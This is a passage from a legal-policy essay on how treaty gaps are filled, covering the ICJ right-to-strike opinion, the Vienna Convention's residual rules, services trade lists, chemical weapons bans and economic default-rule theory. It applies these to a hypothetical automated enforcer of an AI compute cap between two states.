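Under Article 31, later practice can establish what a treaty means only if it shows that the parties agree. The judges found that a significant majority of the convention's parties had accepted the committees' view, but some had openly opposed it, and the judges held that open opposition rules out agreement. They therefore decided to consider the majority's practice later, as supplementary evidence under Article 32, which doesn't require unanimity.

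The judges next turned to other law. The 1966 International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights expressly protects the right to strike. The companion Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of association, and for over 25 years its monitoring committee has read that freedom to include strikes. No treaty with a right to strike binds every party to Convention No. 87, but the International Court of Justice held that a rule can still count in interpreting the convention if it expresses the parties' "common understanding". Only eight parties to the convention had not joined the economic covenant, and only seven had not joined the civil one. Four belonged to neither. Three of these, the Comoros, Cuba and Kiribati, had dealt with ILO committees in ways that suggested they accepted the right. The fourth, Saint Lucia, had never objected to the committees' view, and the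 judges counted that as acceptance.

Tomka complained in his dissent that "inaction is repeatedly elevated into affirmative consent". Judge Nolte, who voted with the majority, also doubted that silence alone could show a common understanding, and preferred to use the covenants as supplementary evidence. Julius Nippert and Simon Geiersbach, who describe these opinions in *(Un)Common Understandings* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), think that decades without an objection do count for something, but they criticize the majority for never explaining when silence amounts to consent.

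Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Japan and Switzerland all told the Court that the convention does not protect strikes. Such opposition was enough to defeat an agreement based on practice, but it did not stop the judges from finding a common understanding based on the covenants. The judges noted that none of the four had made a reservation excluding the right to strike from the economic covenant. That shows these states had accepted a right to strike under that covenant, but not that they had accepted one under Convention No. 87, which was the question before the Court.

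As supplementary evidence, the judges gave "great weight" to the ILO committees and cited regional human rights treaties. The Arab Charter on Human Rights and the Charter of the Organization of American States expressly protect the right to strike. The European Convention on Human Rights doesn't, but the European Court of Human Rights has read the right into it. These sources are not independent, because the European court and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights had both relied on Convention No. 87 and its interpretation within the ILO. Some of the apparent support for the ILO committees' view therefore came from the committees themselves. Judge Abraham called the majority's use of the covenants' monitoring committees circular for a similar reason, since the legal weight of their readings was itself in doubt. An AI enforcer that counts how many authorities support a reading would make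 the same mistake on a larger scale unless it traced where each authority got its view.

### What the drafters had left open

The dissenters' best argument comes from the negotiations. In 1947 the American Federation of Labor suggested asking how far states protected the right to strike, but the UN resolution that started the drafting left that question out. The ILO's secretariat then asked governments in a questionnaire whether the convention should provide that recognising public officials' right of association would "in no way prejudge" their right to strike. Most governments said yes. The Netherlands replied that the convention shouldn't deal with strikes in general, and Norway wanted to keep strikes strictly separate from freedom of association. In its report, the secretariat agreed with several governments that the convention concerned freedom of association "and not … the right to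 strike", which the conference would consider under another agenda item. It put no clause on strikes in the draft.

Tomka concluded that this leaves little doubt that nobody intended to protect strikes, and accused the majority of cherry-picking. The majority answered that nearly all the replies were about public officials, so the drafters' intention on strikes in general was unclear "and the question was left open". The labour-rights lawyer Vogt points out in *The ICJ Upholds a Right to Strike Under Convention No. 87* that the employers had made a stronger claim, that the drafters decided to exclude strikes, which the record doesn't establish.

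The record does support a weaker claim, that at least some governments saw the question and wanted to deal with it elsewhere, so the silence was partly deliberate. This is still a problem for the majority. The record establishes that the parties had not answered the question in 1948, so the case that the convention protects strikes today has to rest mainly on what states did afterwards, and the Court had already found that their practice fell short of agreement.

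The judges settled the meaning from text and purpose, and only then checked whether the negotiating record confirmed their answer. Julia Emtseva, in Völkerrechtsblog's *Workers of the World, Unite… and Strike?* (2026), worries that other courts can now do the same and find any awkward record "inconclusive". But Article 32 prescribes roughly that order, and the majority set out the unhelpful replies in detail. Vice-President Sebutinde thought the text so clear that the judges didn't need to consult the record.

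### A right without limits

The judges expressly declined, for a procedural reason, to determine the "precise content, scope or conditions" of the right they had found. A draft of the ILO's request had also asked whether the Committee of Experts could specify the right's scope and limits, but the governing body removed that question before the vote. As Emtseva notes, the opinion therefore leaves open whether a state may require notice of a strike, impose a cooling-off period or restrict strikes in essential services. Bogg thinks any restriction must still be proportionate and serve a legitimate aim, but he accepts that governments keep wide discretion.

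In *Golder*, too, the judges recognized a right and mostly left its limits for later cases. Courts can do this because they only have to answer the question in front of them, and other people work out the rest. An enforcer usually has to settle the details itself. Suppose it concludes that the cap on computation extends to merged models. To block or allow a particular merger, it must also decide whether to count all the computation behind each model or only part of it, and whether a model counts again when someone merges it a second time. The purpose in the preamble supports some limit on merging but doesn't supply a formula. A and B never made these choices, and the enforcer has a weaker case for any one of them than for having a rule at all.

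### The peace treaties that the Court would not repair

The best-known refusal came in 1950, in the second phase of *Interpretation of Peace Treaties*. Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania had promised to respect human rights in peace treaties they signed in 1947. The United States and Britain accused them of breaking those promises and invoked the treaties' arbitration clause. The clause required each side to appoint one member of a three-person commission and the two sides to choose the third together. If they could not agree within a month, either could ask the UN Secretary-General to choose. The three governments did not appoint their members.

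In March 1950 the International Court of Justice held that Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania were obliged to appoint their members to the commissions that settled disputes under their peace treaties. They still refused, and in July the Court was asked whether the Secretary-General could appoint the third member anyway, so that a commission of two could start work. It held by eleven votes to two that he could not. The treaties gave him that power only if the parties failed to agree on the third member, and they had not reached that stage. The treaties also provided for a commission of three that decided by majority, while a commission of two could decide only if both members agreed.

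The principle of effectiveness seemed to support the opposite answer, since the court's refusal let any party disable the clause by breaching it. The judges accepted that the appointment machinery had failed and that a state is responsible for breaching its duty to appoint. But they held that effectiveness could not give the clause a meaning contrary to its letter and spirit. They said their duty was "to interpret the Treaties, not to revise them". Judge Read, dissenting, thought a government should not be able to use its own default as a defence. Drafters have since learned to include the missing term. Under the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, for example, the president of the convention's tribunal can appoint an arbitrator if a state fails to appoint its own.

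Read's point about fairness is hard to dismiss, but the majority's distinction is workable. In *Golder* and the strike case, the judges read more into a general guarantee without altering any specific arrangement. In the peace treaties, the parties had specified who appoints whom and when, and the proposed repair would have replaced that arrangement. The same caution applies when an institution claims powers that its treaty does not mention.

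The line is less firm when whoever fills the gap can choose how to word the missing term. If the enforcer counts three separate runs as one because A later merged the results, it contradicts the compute treaty's definition of a run, and the peace treaties case suggests it should stop. If it instead keeps the definition and adds a prohibition on merging, it doesn't contradict the text, but A loses the same freedom. A court would consider the effect as well as the wording, and might ask whether A and B chose a narrow definition in order to leave other methods unrestricted. A program that checks only for conflict with the text would always allow the added prohibition.

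### The case against filling from purpose

Treaties rarely have a single purpose. Convention No. 87 aims at freedom of association, better working conditions and peace, and it also requires unions to obey national law. Interpreters can also describe a single aim broadly or narrowly. Strikes plainly serve the aim of letting workers defend their interests, but they are irrelevant if the aim is, as Tomka thought, to protect the founding and internal independence of unions. The choice of description therefore largely determines the result, and states know this when they draft preambles.

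Defenders of the method reply that the operative clauses narrow the choice. Article 10 of the labour convention defines organisations by their function of defending interests, which counts against Tomka's narrower description. This reply works when the clauses are informative, but less well for the cap on computation, where the preamble gives only one aim and the operative clause only one number. The cap suggests a second, unwritten aim, since it leaves all computation below it free. An enforcer that relies only on the preamble will give that freedom too little weight whenever it fills a gap.

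A related objection is that the compromise is itself one of the treaty's purposes. A and B agreed to slow powerful systems only to a certain extent and with a certain burden, and those limits are as much a part of their bargain as the aim. This is surely right about anything they specified, which is why nobody may lower the cap by citing the preamble. The objection is weaker on matters they never considered. If merging was unknown when they signed, neither side gave anything up to keep it unrestricted, so an enforcer that restricts it doesn't undo a concession. But the lack of a bargain over merging doesn't prove that A consented to the restriction, which may impose a burden A would have refused.

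Deliberate silence is the most serious problem, because a court that fills it gives one side what it failed to win in the negotiations. Judge Xue made a similar complaint about the strike opinion, which she called "human rights advocacy rather than treaty interpretation". Governments that lose this way may refuse to sign the next treaty or insist on a long list of exclusions.

One reply is that reading the silence as an exclusion also favours somebody. The unions never obtained a clause granting the right to strike, and the employers never obtained one denying it. The judges in the *Lotus* case used this argument about Article 15 of the Lausanne convention, where both sides' proposals had failed. But the two failures are not quite equal, because a state that refuses a term normally expects to remain as free as it was before and needs no clause for that. The International Court protected that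 expectation in 1951, when it refused to read a duty to surrender a refugee into an asylum convention that was silent on the point.

A better reply is that states change their minds, so the refusal in 1948 need not bind governments in 2026. By then most parties to Convention No. 87 had accepted a right to strike in some form. This is Quane's point that deadlocks can end with time, and it is the most persuasive defence of the Court's result. But the treaty's purpose was the same in 1948, when the question was open, so purpose alone cannot have settled it, though evidence of later agreement might. With only two parties there is no majority to count, so the enforcer would have to show that A itself has come to accept a limit on merging.

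In the version of the merging case where A had refused B's ban, an enforcer that takes the four steps in order will probably propose B's ban, find no clause that contradicts it, and then read the negotiating record only to confirm the conclusion it has already reached. The designers could avoid this by making the enforcer search the record before it proposes any term, and by forbidding it to supply a term that a party had refused and not since accepted. This safeguard fails where the record is closed or missing.

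## What defaults do treaties and treaty law already contain?

Often a written rule already establishes what a treaty's silence means, so an enforcer doesn't have to search the negotiating record. Many treaties contain a clause for matters they leave out. For a few questions that come up under every treaty, such as how to leave it, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supplies a default rule. These defaults differ on whether silence permits an action. Parties usually can't leave a treaty that has no exit clause, but they can usually make some reservations to a treaty that has no clause on reservations.

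### The Vienna Convention's residual rules

Lawyers call the convention's own defaults residual rules, and there are dozens of them. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, counts thirteen articles on ending or leaving a treaty alone. Four rules show how much the direction varies:

| What the treaty leaves out | Residual rule | Effect on a party |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a party may withdraw (Article 56) | It may not, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave | Restricts it |
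| Whether a party may make reservations (Article 19) | It may, unless the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose | Leaves it free |
| Whether the treaty covers the past (Article 28) | It doesn't cover acts, or situations that ended, before it took effect for that party | Leaves it free |
| Where the treaty applies (Article 29) | It applies to each party's entire territory | Restricts it |

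A state generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause, which protects the states that have relied on it. A state that has scrapped weapons because its rivals promised to do the same would lose a great deal if those rivals could leave at will. In 1963 Sir Humphrey Waldock, who prepared the drafts of the rule, told the International Law Commission that he might have gone "rather far" in admitting an implied right to leave. The commission's final text presumed that there was no such right, and the states that met in Vienna then added an exception for treaties whose nature implies one. Lawyers usually apply this exception to alliances but not to border treaties. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause, and the UN Secretary-General replied that it would need the consent of every other party.

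A state that can use one of the exceptions must still give twelve months' notice, which is slow for some subjects. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a hypothetical cap on training computation agreed by the NATO states and China. Finke recommends a withdrawal clause with four months' notice, because an outsider might build a rival data centre in about that time. If states A and B forgot to include the clause, Article 56 would probably prevent either from withdrawing. Even if A successfully argued that the nature of the treaty implied a right to withdraw, it would have to wait three times as long as Finke recommends. Finke suggests that a rival catching up from outside might count as a fundamental change of circumstances, which Article 62 accepts as a ground for withdrawal in narrow cases. But Article 62 requires a change that the parties did not foresee,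 and anyone negotiating such a cap would surely discuss outsiders.

A reservation is a statement a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or change a term for itself. Until the 1950s, a reservation usually needed the consent of every party. The International Court of Justice relaxed this requirement in its 1951 opinion on the Genocide Convention, and the Vienna Convention followed because a treaty open to reservations attracts more members. Under the Vienna Convention's default for silence, a state that does not object within twelve months of notification is generally counted as having accepted the reservation. Critics of the Court's 2026 strike opinion complained that the judges never explained when silence amounts to consent, whereas the Vienna Convention sets a deadline for reservations. The presumption reverses when a treaty has only a few parties and makes sense only if all of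 them apply all of it. A reservation to such a treaty needs every party's acceptance. In a treaty between two parties, a reservation is in effect an offer to renegotiate.

Under Article 28, the rule on the past, states are not responsible for conduct that no treaty forbade at the time. In 2012 the International Court held that Senegal's duty under the Convention against Torture to prosecute Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, did not extend to acts before the convention bound Senegal. Similarly, if A trained an oversized model before the compute treaty took effect, it committed no breach, but merging that model with another afterwards would be a new act, which Article 28 would not excuse. Article 29, the rule on territory, stops a government from exempting the province where it keeps its data centres. It does not settle whether A may do the merging in a third country, because its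 drafters dealt only with the parties' own territory.

Each rule is a guess about what most parties would have wanted on that subject. A programmer who applied the *Lotus* principle to every subject would get the rules on withdrawal and territory wrong.

### Clauses that fix the default in the text

The best-known treaty clause about gaps, the Martens clause, comes from the laws of war. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, the large military powers could not agree with Belgium and other small states on whether civilians who took up arms against an occupying army were lawful fighters. Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate, resolved the disagreement with a declaration that went into the preamble. Under it, people in cases the written rules do not cover remain protected by international law derived from custom, the laws of humanity and the public conscience. The parties also stated in the preamble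 that they did not mean to leave such cases to the "arbitrary judgment" of commanders. States have repeated the clause ever since, and in 1977 they put it in the main text of a protocol to the Geneva Conventions.

The legal effect of the Martens clause is unsettled. In the nuclear weapons case of 1996, Britain argued for the narrowest reading, that the clause only reminds armies that customary law still binds them where the treaty has no term. Judge Shahabuddeen thought that humanity and public conscience could make a weapon unlawful by themselves. The International Court called the clause an effective response to fast-changing military technology but did not choose between the two readings. Four years later, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a middle position, that these principles should guide a judge when a written rule is imprecise but are not a separate source of law. The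 narrow reading would be easy to program, since the two-step check already includes a search of general international law. The broad reading would require software to measure the public conscience, and no lawyer has explained how it could do so.

Under the final clause of the preamble to the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, matters that the convention does not regulate "continue to be governed by the rules and principles of general international law". The clause refers the reader to custom without specifying what custom requires, and states can still dispute whether the convention regulates a matter at all. For example, the convention lets archipelagic states such as Indonesia draw baselines, the lines from which a state measures its sea zones, around their outermost islands. It has no such provision for a mainland state with island groups offshore. In 2016, the arbitrators in the Philippines'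 case against China decided that, by allowing such baselines to some states on conditions, the convention ruled them out for others. The Chinese Society of International Law argued in 2018 that the convention instead leaves these island groups to custom, which the society thought favoured China. The preamble's clause cannot resolve this disagreement over whether the convention leaves a gap.

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 deliberately leaves sovereignty over Antarctica unsettled and forbids states to draw conclusions from that silence. Seven of its twelve original parties claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of these claims and kept the option of making their own. Under Article IV, a state that joins the treaty neither gives up its own claim nor recognises anyone else's. While the treaty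 is in force, nothing a state does can support or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an existing one.

Later practice can ordinarily help establish what a treaty means, so a government that disagrees with that practice has to keep protesting. Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty removes that need on the question of sovereignty. A similar clause would keep an enforcer's routine decisions from becoming law because nobody complained. But some people need the answer the parties have put off. If a tourist commits a crime in Antarctica, the treaty doesn't settle who may try the case and only requires the governments concerned to consult. Freezing legal positions also doesn't restrict activity, and states have gone on building stations in Antarctica. If A and B froze their dispute about merging in the same way, A could not cite its mergers as precedent, but it would keep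 the merged models. They would need a separate standstill to stop further merging.

### Positive and negative lists in services trade

Trade negotiators have two standard ways to decide what silence means for hundreds of services. With a positive list, a state opens only the sectors it names and makes no commitment on the rest. With a negative list, it opens every sector except those it names. The World Trade Organization's General Agreement on Trade in Services, in force since 1995, uses positive lists for two central duties, letting foreign suppliers into the market and treating them no worse than domestic ones. The North American Free Trade Agreement of 1994 used negative lists, and many later agreements did the same.

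Whether these defaults are permissive depends on whose conduct is in question. A positive list is permissive for governments, which may keep foreigners out of any sector they have not listed, but a foreign bank has a right of entry only where the list grants one. An instruction to "treat silence as permission" would therefore be useless to an enforcer of a trade agreement unless it specified who receives the permission. The default in the services agreement also changes once a state lists a sector. The state must then write down every restriction on market access that it wants to keep, and any it forgets becomes a breach.

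Under a positive list, a cautious state names few sectors, defines them narrowly and writes "unbound" wherever it wants no commitment. A negative list requires more foresight. States typically attach one annex for the restrictive laws they already have and another for sectors where they want to remain free to pass new ones. A service that nobody has invented yet fits neither annex, so it would be open from the day it appeared. In the Trans-Pacific Partnership, Japan protected itself by adding its own default rule for unforeseen gaps, a reservation for new services that its government neither recognised nor should have recognised when the agreement took effect.

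A positive list can also bind a state to open a market it did not mean to open. In *US–Gambling*, which the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body decided in 2005, Antigua and Barbuda challenged American laws that stopped its online casinos from serving customers in the United States. The American list did not mention gambling, but it opened "other recreational services (except sporting)" with no limit on supply from abroad. The United States replied that it had never meant to include gambling and that the exception for "sporting" covered it anyway. The Appellate Body looked for the common intention of all the members rather than that of the United States alone. It consulted the classification negotiators had used to draw up their lists, which placed gambling under other recreational services and separately from sport. The United States had therefore promised an open market in gambling,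 and its ban on remote gambling amounted to a quota of zero.

The United States also relied on an exception for measures that protect public morals. The Appellate Body accepted that the laws were necessary for that purpose, but found that the United States had not shown that it applied them evenly, because another statute appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races. The United States left its laws in place and in 2007 began the procedure for withdrawing the commitment, which obliged it to negotiate compensation with other members. Later that year, arbitrators allowed Antigua to retaliate by suspending intellectual property obligations worth up to 21 million dollars a year.

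The dispute in this case was about whether gambling was on the American list, not about the positive-list default. A program that searched the list for the word "gambling" would have wrongly reported that the United States had made no commitment. Boundaries between categories will matter as much in a compute treaty. If a schedule restricts "training methods" and A calls merging an editing method, nobody can apply the default until someone decides whether merging is a training method.

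### Two bans on chemical weapons

How often a treaty's default applies depends on how broadly the treaty describes its subject. Canfil (2026), in *Convergent Flexibility*, distinguishes vague wording from general wording, which names a broad category. An 1885 park rule against "horse-drawn carriages" would not have covered the motor car, which appeared a year later, but a rule against "vehicles" would have. Canfil argues that general wording leads even opposed governments to agree that a treaty restricts a new technology, whereas specific wording leaves the technology unrestricted.

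To test this, Canfil ran a writing contest with about 25,000 dollars in prizes. The 450 entrants, practising lawyers and advanced law students, each advised on whether an invented treaty restricted a new satellite. Canfil varied the treaty's wording, the novelty of the satellite's orbit, and the client, which was either an impartial registry or the government that had built the satellite. When the wording was specific, entrants readily applied the limit to a satellite in a familiar orbit but not to one in an unfamiliar orbit, and the estimated effect was nearly five points on a seven-point scale. When the wording was more general, they tended to apply the limit to both. The client made no significant difference to their conclusions, but entrants advising the government argued more from its credibility and less from the plain meaning of the text.

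The result concerns people with American legal training and a single invented treaty, so it applies to AI enforcers only by analogy. Within those limits, it is good evidence that a treaty's wording can determine whether a new case becomes a gap. Canfil then looks for the same effect in the history of chemical weapons, where the evidence is weaker.

The 1925 Geneva Protocol, which has fewer than 350 words, forbids the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and of all analogous materials. In March 1965 news broke that American and South Vietnamese forces were using new and stronger kinds of tear gas. The United States had not yet joined the protocol, but other governments, including allies, objected. When President Nixon later wanted to join, an official review concluded that opinion probably favoured reading the protocol as a ban on tear gas, and that only Australia and Portugal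 would openly support the view that it allowed tear gas. President Ford then renounced the use of tear gas in war, and the United States joined. Canfil counts this as a success for general wording.

The protocol's general wording made it embarrassing to claim that tear gas was allowed, but it did not end the dispute. In 1969 the UN General Assembly endorsed the restrictive reading, which banned tear gas, by 80 votes to 3, but 36 states abstained. Britain announced soon afterwards that the common tear gas CS fell outside the ban. Ford's order of 1975 renounced only first use, as a matter of national policy, and kept exceptions for defensive purposes such as rescuing aircrews. His officials still maintained that the protocol did not cover tear gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 settled the dispute by expressly prohibiting riot control agents as a method of warfare.

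Canfil uses that convention as his example of failure. According to the article, the convention lists every banned substance by chemical structure and omitted novichok, a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. When somebody used novichok in 2018 against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England, other states therefore could not allege a breach and had to amend the treaty. The article also reports that Skripal, his daughter and four others died, but *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) records that the agent killed only one person in Britain, Dawn Sturgess, who had sprayed herself from a discarded perfume bottle.

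Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in the text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), defines chemical weapons as all toxic chemicals "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", provided that their types and quantities fit those purposes. The permitted purposes are peaceful uses, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement. Lawyers call this purpose-based definition the general purpose criterion. The convention's lists, known as schedules, identify chemicals for declaration and inspection. An annex states that the schedules do not define chemical weapons, as The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* points out, and the same blog describes the treaty's "default condition" as prohibition. One criterion in the guidelines for the strictest schedule, reprinted by the OPCW (2019),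 is whether a chemical has already served as a chemical weapon under Article II, which would make no sense if only listed chemicals could be weapons.

Governments have acted on this reading. In March 2018 the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and the United States declared that any use of such an agent by a party was a clear violation of the convention, twenty months before the parties agreed to list any novichok. After the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in August 2020, the OPCW (2020) found a nerve agent that was on no schedule. The organisation's head had already said that poisoning anyone with a nerve agent counts as using a chemical weapon, according to The Moscow Times' *Chemical Arms Watchdog Voices Grave Concern Over Navalny Case* (2020). In February 2026 five European states attributed Navalny's death in prison to epibatidine, a frog toxin, and reported a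 Russian breach of the convention (Government of Sweden, *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands*, 2026). OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that the strictest schedule names only two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. The ban therefore always covered novichoks and epibatidine, whether or not a schedule listed them.

Canfil's theory does fit the schedules. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed a description broad enough to cover hundreds of billions of possible molecules, and Russia responded with much narrower ones. The compromise took effect in June 2020. It was the first change to the schedules, according to Arms Control Today's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The agent used to poison Navalny two months later apparently had a different chemical branch from the newly listed agents, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation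 Studies' *Bringing “Novichok” nerve agents under control* recommends listing that branch too, to help inspectors and export officials. The specific wording failed much as Canfil predicts, but the gap weakened monitoring and left the prohibition intact. The convention needs schedules because inspectors cannot track every toxic chemical. Chlorine, for example, is on no schedule, and industry makes more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, but releasing it to kill people is still a use of chemical weapons.

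A broad ban still has to be enforced. Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* reports that the OPCW's staff confirmed the use of novichok in both poisonings but never formally found Russia in breach. Russia now argues that toxins such as epibatidine belong solely under the Biological Weapons Convention, where complaints go to the UN Security Council, in which Russia has a veto. The exceptions to the general purpose criterion also contain silences. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows toxic chemicals for law enforcement without saying which ones, and some governments were interested in sprayed anaesthetics for police use. The parties closed much of this gap only in 2021, when they decided by vote that using such chemicals as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement.

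If A and B had followed this pattern, their treaty would ban building a model above a stated capability by any method, except for listed purposes. A separate schedule would name the methods each state must report. The ban would cover merging from the first day, even if nobody had thought to include it in the schedule. The enforcer would then have to judge what a model can do and what A wants it for, neither of which appears in computing records.

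## Which default would leave the parties best off?

The residual rules of the Vienna Convention are guesses about what most parties would want. Economists who study contracts test such guesses by asking which default leaves the parties with the largest joint gain after the costs of negotiating and drafting. Nearly all of this work deals with private contracts or trade agreements, so it applies to AI enforcers only by analogy. The numbers below for states A and B are hypothetical.

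### Why sensible parties leave gaps

Drafting is expensive, and some gaps do so little harm that closing them isn't worth the cost. Staiger (2012) points out in *Trade Agreements, Incomplete Contracts and Offshoring* that the World Trade Organization's agreement fills 24,000 pages and still doesn't come close to covering every contingency. With Henrik Horn and Giovanni Maggi, Staiger built a model in which every policy and contingency that a treaty mentions adds to its cost. In that model, it is never optimal to restrict domestic subsidies while leaving tariffs free, but it can be optimal to restrict tariffs and leave subsidies free. Governments will then misuse subsidies to some extent, which does more damage when subsidies are a good substitute for tariffs.

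Merging models may substitute for a large training run, much as subsidies may substitute for tariffs. If merging yields a model almost as powerful as one large run would, leaving it out of the compute treaty harms B a great deal. If merging works badly, A and B are right to leave it out.

Other gaps come from ignorance, which may be on one side only. A state that foresees an event may keep quiet because it would have to make a concession if it raised the subject.

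None of this explains why parties leave out events that both foresee and could easily describe. *More is Less* (Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart, 2023) suggests that a clause about one event becomes a reference point when the parties later negotiate about another. If A and B wrote a rule for merging, each would cite it when a third technique appeared, and they might find it harder to agree than if they had written nothing. A gap can therefore be worth keeping even when a clause would be easy to write.

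### Majoritarian and penalty defaults

When parties leave a gap to save the time and expense of drafting, the usual advice is to fill it with a majoritarian default, which is the term most parties would have written. Most parties can then stay silent, and only those with unusual wishes have to draft a clause.

Shavell (2006) showed that courts choosing a default need to consider what suits the parties who write their own terms, as well as those who leave the gap. Suppose courts fill a gap with the term that only a minority of parties wants. The majority will write their own terms, and only the minority will leave the gap. The courts' term then suits everyone who relies on it, but the majority has paid for drafting that the opposite rule would have made unnecessary. An enforcer that used the gap cases it handled to learn what parties want would overlook the parties its default didn't suit,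 because they would already have written their own terms.

Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner proposed a different kind of default in 1989, the penalty default. *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law* (Boardman 2013) explains that it fills the gap with a term that at least one party dislikes, which gives that party a reason to write a different one. Their best-known example is *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), an English case in which a carrier delivered a mill's broken shaft late and the mill stood idle. The court refused to make the carrier pay for lost profits that it could not have foreseen. A miller with an unusual amount at stake therefore has to tell the carrier beforehand, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

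Scholars disagree about whether courts use penalty defaults. Posner (2006) titled his article *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law*, and Ayres answered in the same issue with "Ya-Huh: There Are and Should Be Penalty Defaults", according to the contents page of the Florida State University Law Review's *Volume 33, Issue 3* (2006). Posner's claim is about existing law, so even if he is right, two states could still choose to adopt a penalty default, though they would have less experience to draw on.

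In the compute treaty, a prohibitive default could work as a penalty default. The state that plans to merge models usually knows more about merging than its rival does. If silence means prohibition, that state must raise the subject during the talks or give up the plan. A permissive default would leave it to the rival to raise the subject, and the rival may not know that the issue exists.

But a penalty only affects a state that has something to disclose. When neither side foresaw merging, a prohibitive default draws out no information and blocks the conduct even if it would be useful. The default can also fail when A does know about merging, because asking for permission would reveal to B that A has found a way to do it, and B might start its own programme. A may then prefer to say nothing and look for another route.

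### What it costs to write the clause

Suppose A and B both see that merging might become practical during the life of the treaty, and put the probability at 0.2. If it does and A merges its models, A gains 10 and B loses 25. A clause on merging costs each side 1 to negotiate and write. Multiplying the gains and losses by 0.2 and subtracting the cost of any clause gives the expected results:

| Default and clause | A | B | Jointly |
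|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive, no clause | +2 | −5 | −3 |
| Permissive, with a clause banning merging | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Prohibitive, no clause | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under a permissive default, the ban makes A worse off by 3 and B better off by 4, so the two states will write it only if B can pay A something between 3 and 4. Under a prohibitive default, they don't need to write anything. A might ask for permission to merge, but that clause would be worth at most 1 to A and would make B worse off by 6, so they would not agree to it.

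This bargain could fail because it depends on a payment, and states rarely pay each other cash for a clause. Maggi (2011), in *Trade Agreements as Incomplete Contracts*, observes that governments have no efficient way to compensate one another, and that in trade they usually do it by raising their own tariffs, which wastes part of the value. B will offer at most 4 and A will accept no less than 3, so no payment works if less than three quarters of what B gives up reaches A. The parties then stay with the gap and its joint loss of 3.

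Prohibition is the better default in the example because merging there does more harm than good. If A gained 25 and B lost 10, the permissive default would need no clause and give the parties an expected joint gain of 3. Under a prohibitive default, they would have to write a permission, with A now paying B between 3 and 4. Their joint gain would then be 1, or nothing if the payment failed. The example therefore shows that a default in the wrong direction leaves the parties worse off even when they notice it and can bargain, but not that prohibition is generally cheaper.

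The parties could also let A merge and charge it for the harm, which lawyers call a liability rule. A would give up a merger worth 10 if the charge were 25, but would go ahead with one worth 25 if the charge were 10. Maggi reports that in his work with Staiger such rules tend to do best when governments are very unsure whether the conduct will benefit them jointly, and worse when transferring compensation is costly. An enforcer would also have to measure B's loss, which is harder than deciding whether there is one.

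### Gaps left by disagreement

These calculations all assume that the parties would have agreed on something if drafting had been free. That assumption is false when they tried to agree and failed. Ben-Shahar (2004), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, argues that neither a majoritarian nor a penalty default suits such a gap. Each party kept a veto over the missing term, and any term the parties can predict takes that veto away.

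Ben-Shahar would instead let either party enforce the agreement, but only with the missing term set as favourably to the other party as is reasonable. His example is a lease that omits the rent, where reasonable rents run from 3,000 to 5,000 dollars a month. A majoritarian court might set the rent at 4,000, and a court that wanted to penalise the landlord for vague drafting would set it at 3,000. Under Ben-Shahar's rule, a tenant who sues must pay 5,000 and a landlord who sues can collect only 3,000. The other party has little reason to object, since nobody keeps a veto in order to reject the best terms available. American courts have sometimes done much the same. In one case a buyer agreed to pay 50,000 dollars for 16 of the seller's 450 acres, and the seller backed out before they had chosen which 16. The court enforced the sale but let the seller choose.

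In the version of the merging case where A refused B's ban and both signed anyway, B is seeking to restrict A, and the term most favourable to A is no restriction. Ben-Shahar's rule therefore permits what B wanted to ban. It does so without relying on the *Lotus* principle, because its basis is that A kept a veto over this particular term. The rule's words "within reason" matter if the parties agreed that merged runs count together but left the formula open. Total freedom would then contradict what A accepted, so B could hold A to the loosest reasonable formula.

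The rule is harder to apply to treaties than this suggests. It depends on who is suing, and an automatic enforcer acts without a plaintiff, so its designers would have to treat whichever state it restrains as the defendant. Ben-Shahar also expects his rule to help parties reach full agreement, because neither can freely abandon the partial deal. That is plausible for a landlord and a tenant who both want a lease, but a state that is content with the gap has little reason to resume negotiating.

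Some disagreements are only about how to divide a gain, such as which state may use more of a shared allowance of computation. Ben-Shahar (2009), in *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules*, points out that no single answer makes the parties jointly best off, since whatever one gains the other loses. He explores filling these gaps in favour of the stronger bargainer, as the parties would probably have done. An enforcer that did this would have to measure the power of two states, and the weaker state would be unlikely to accept it.

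### When a tribunal should fill gaps

*The Role of Dispute Settlement Procedures in International Trade Agreements* (Maggi and Staiger 2011) contains the model closest to a purposive enforcer. The paper examines how far governments should let a trade tribunal go beyond enforcing clear obligations. In the model, as Staiger describes it in his lectures, an importing government chooses between free trade and protection. Protection always benefits the importer and hurts the exporter, but whether it leaves the two worse off overall depends on circumstances that are too costly to list in a treaty. The treaty may be silent, which leaves the importer free to choose; rigid, requiring free trade whatever happens; or vague, allowing protection only if, say, there is "substantial injury" to an industry. The governments may tell the tribunal to fill the silence, make exceptions to the rigid rule or interpret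 the vague one, or they may forbid all three.

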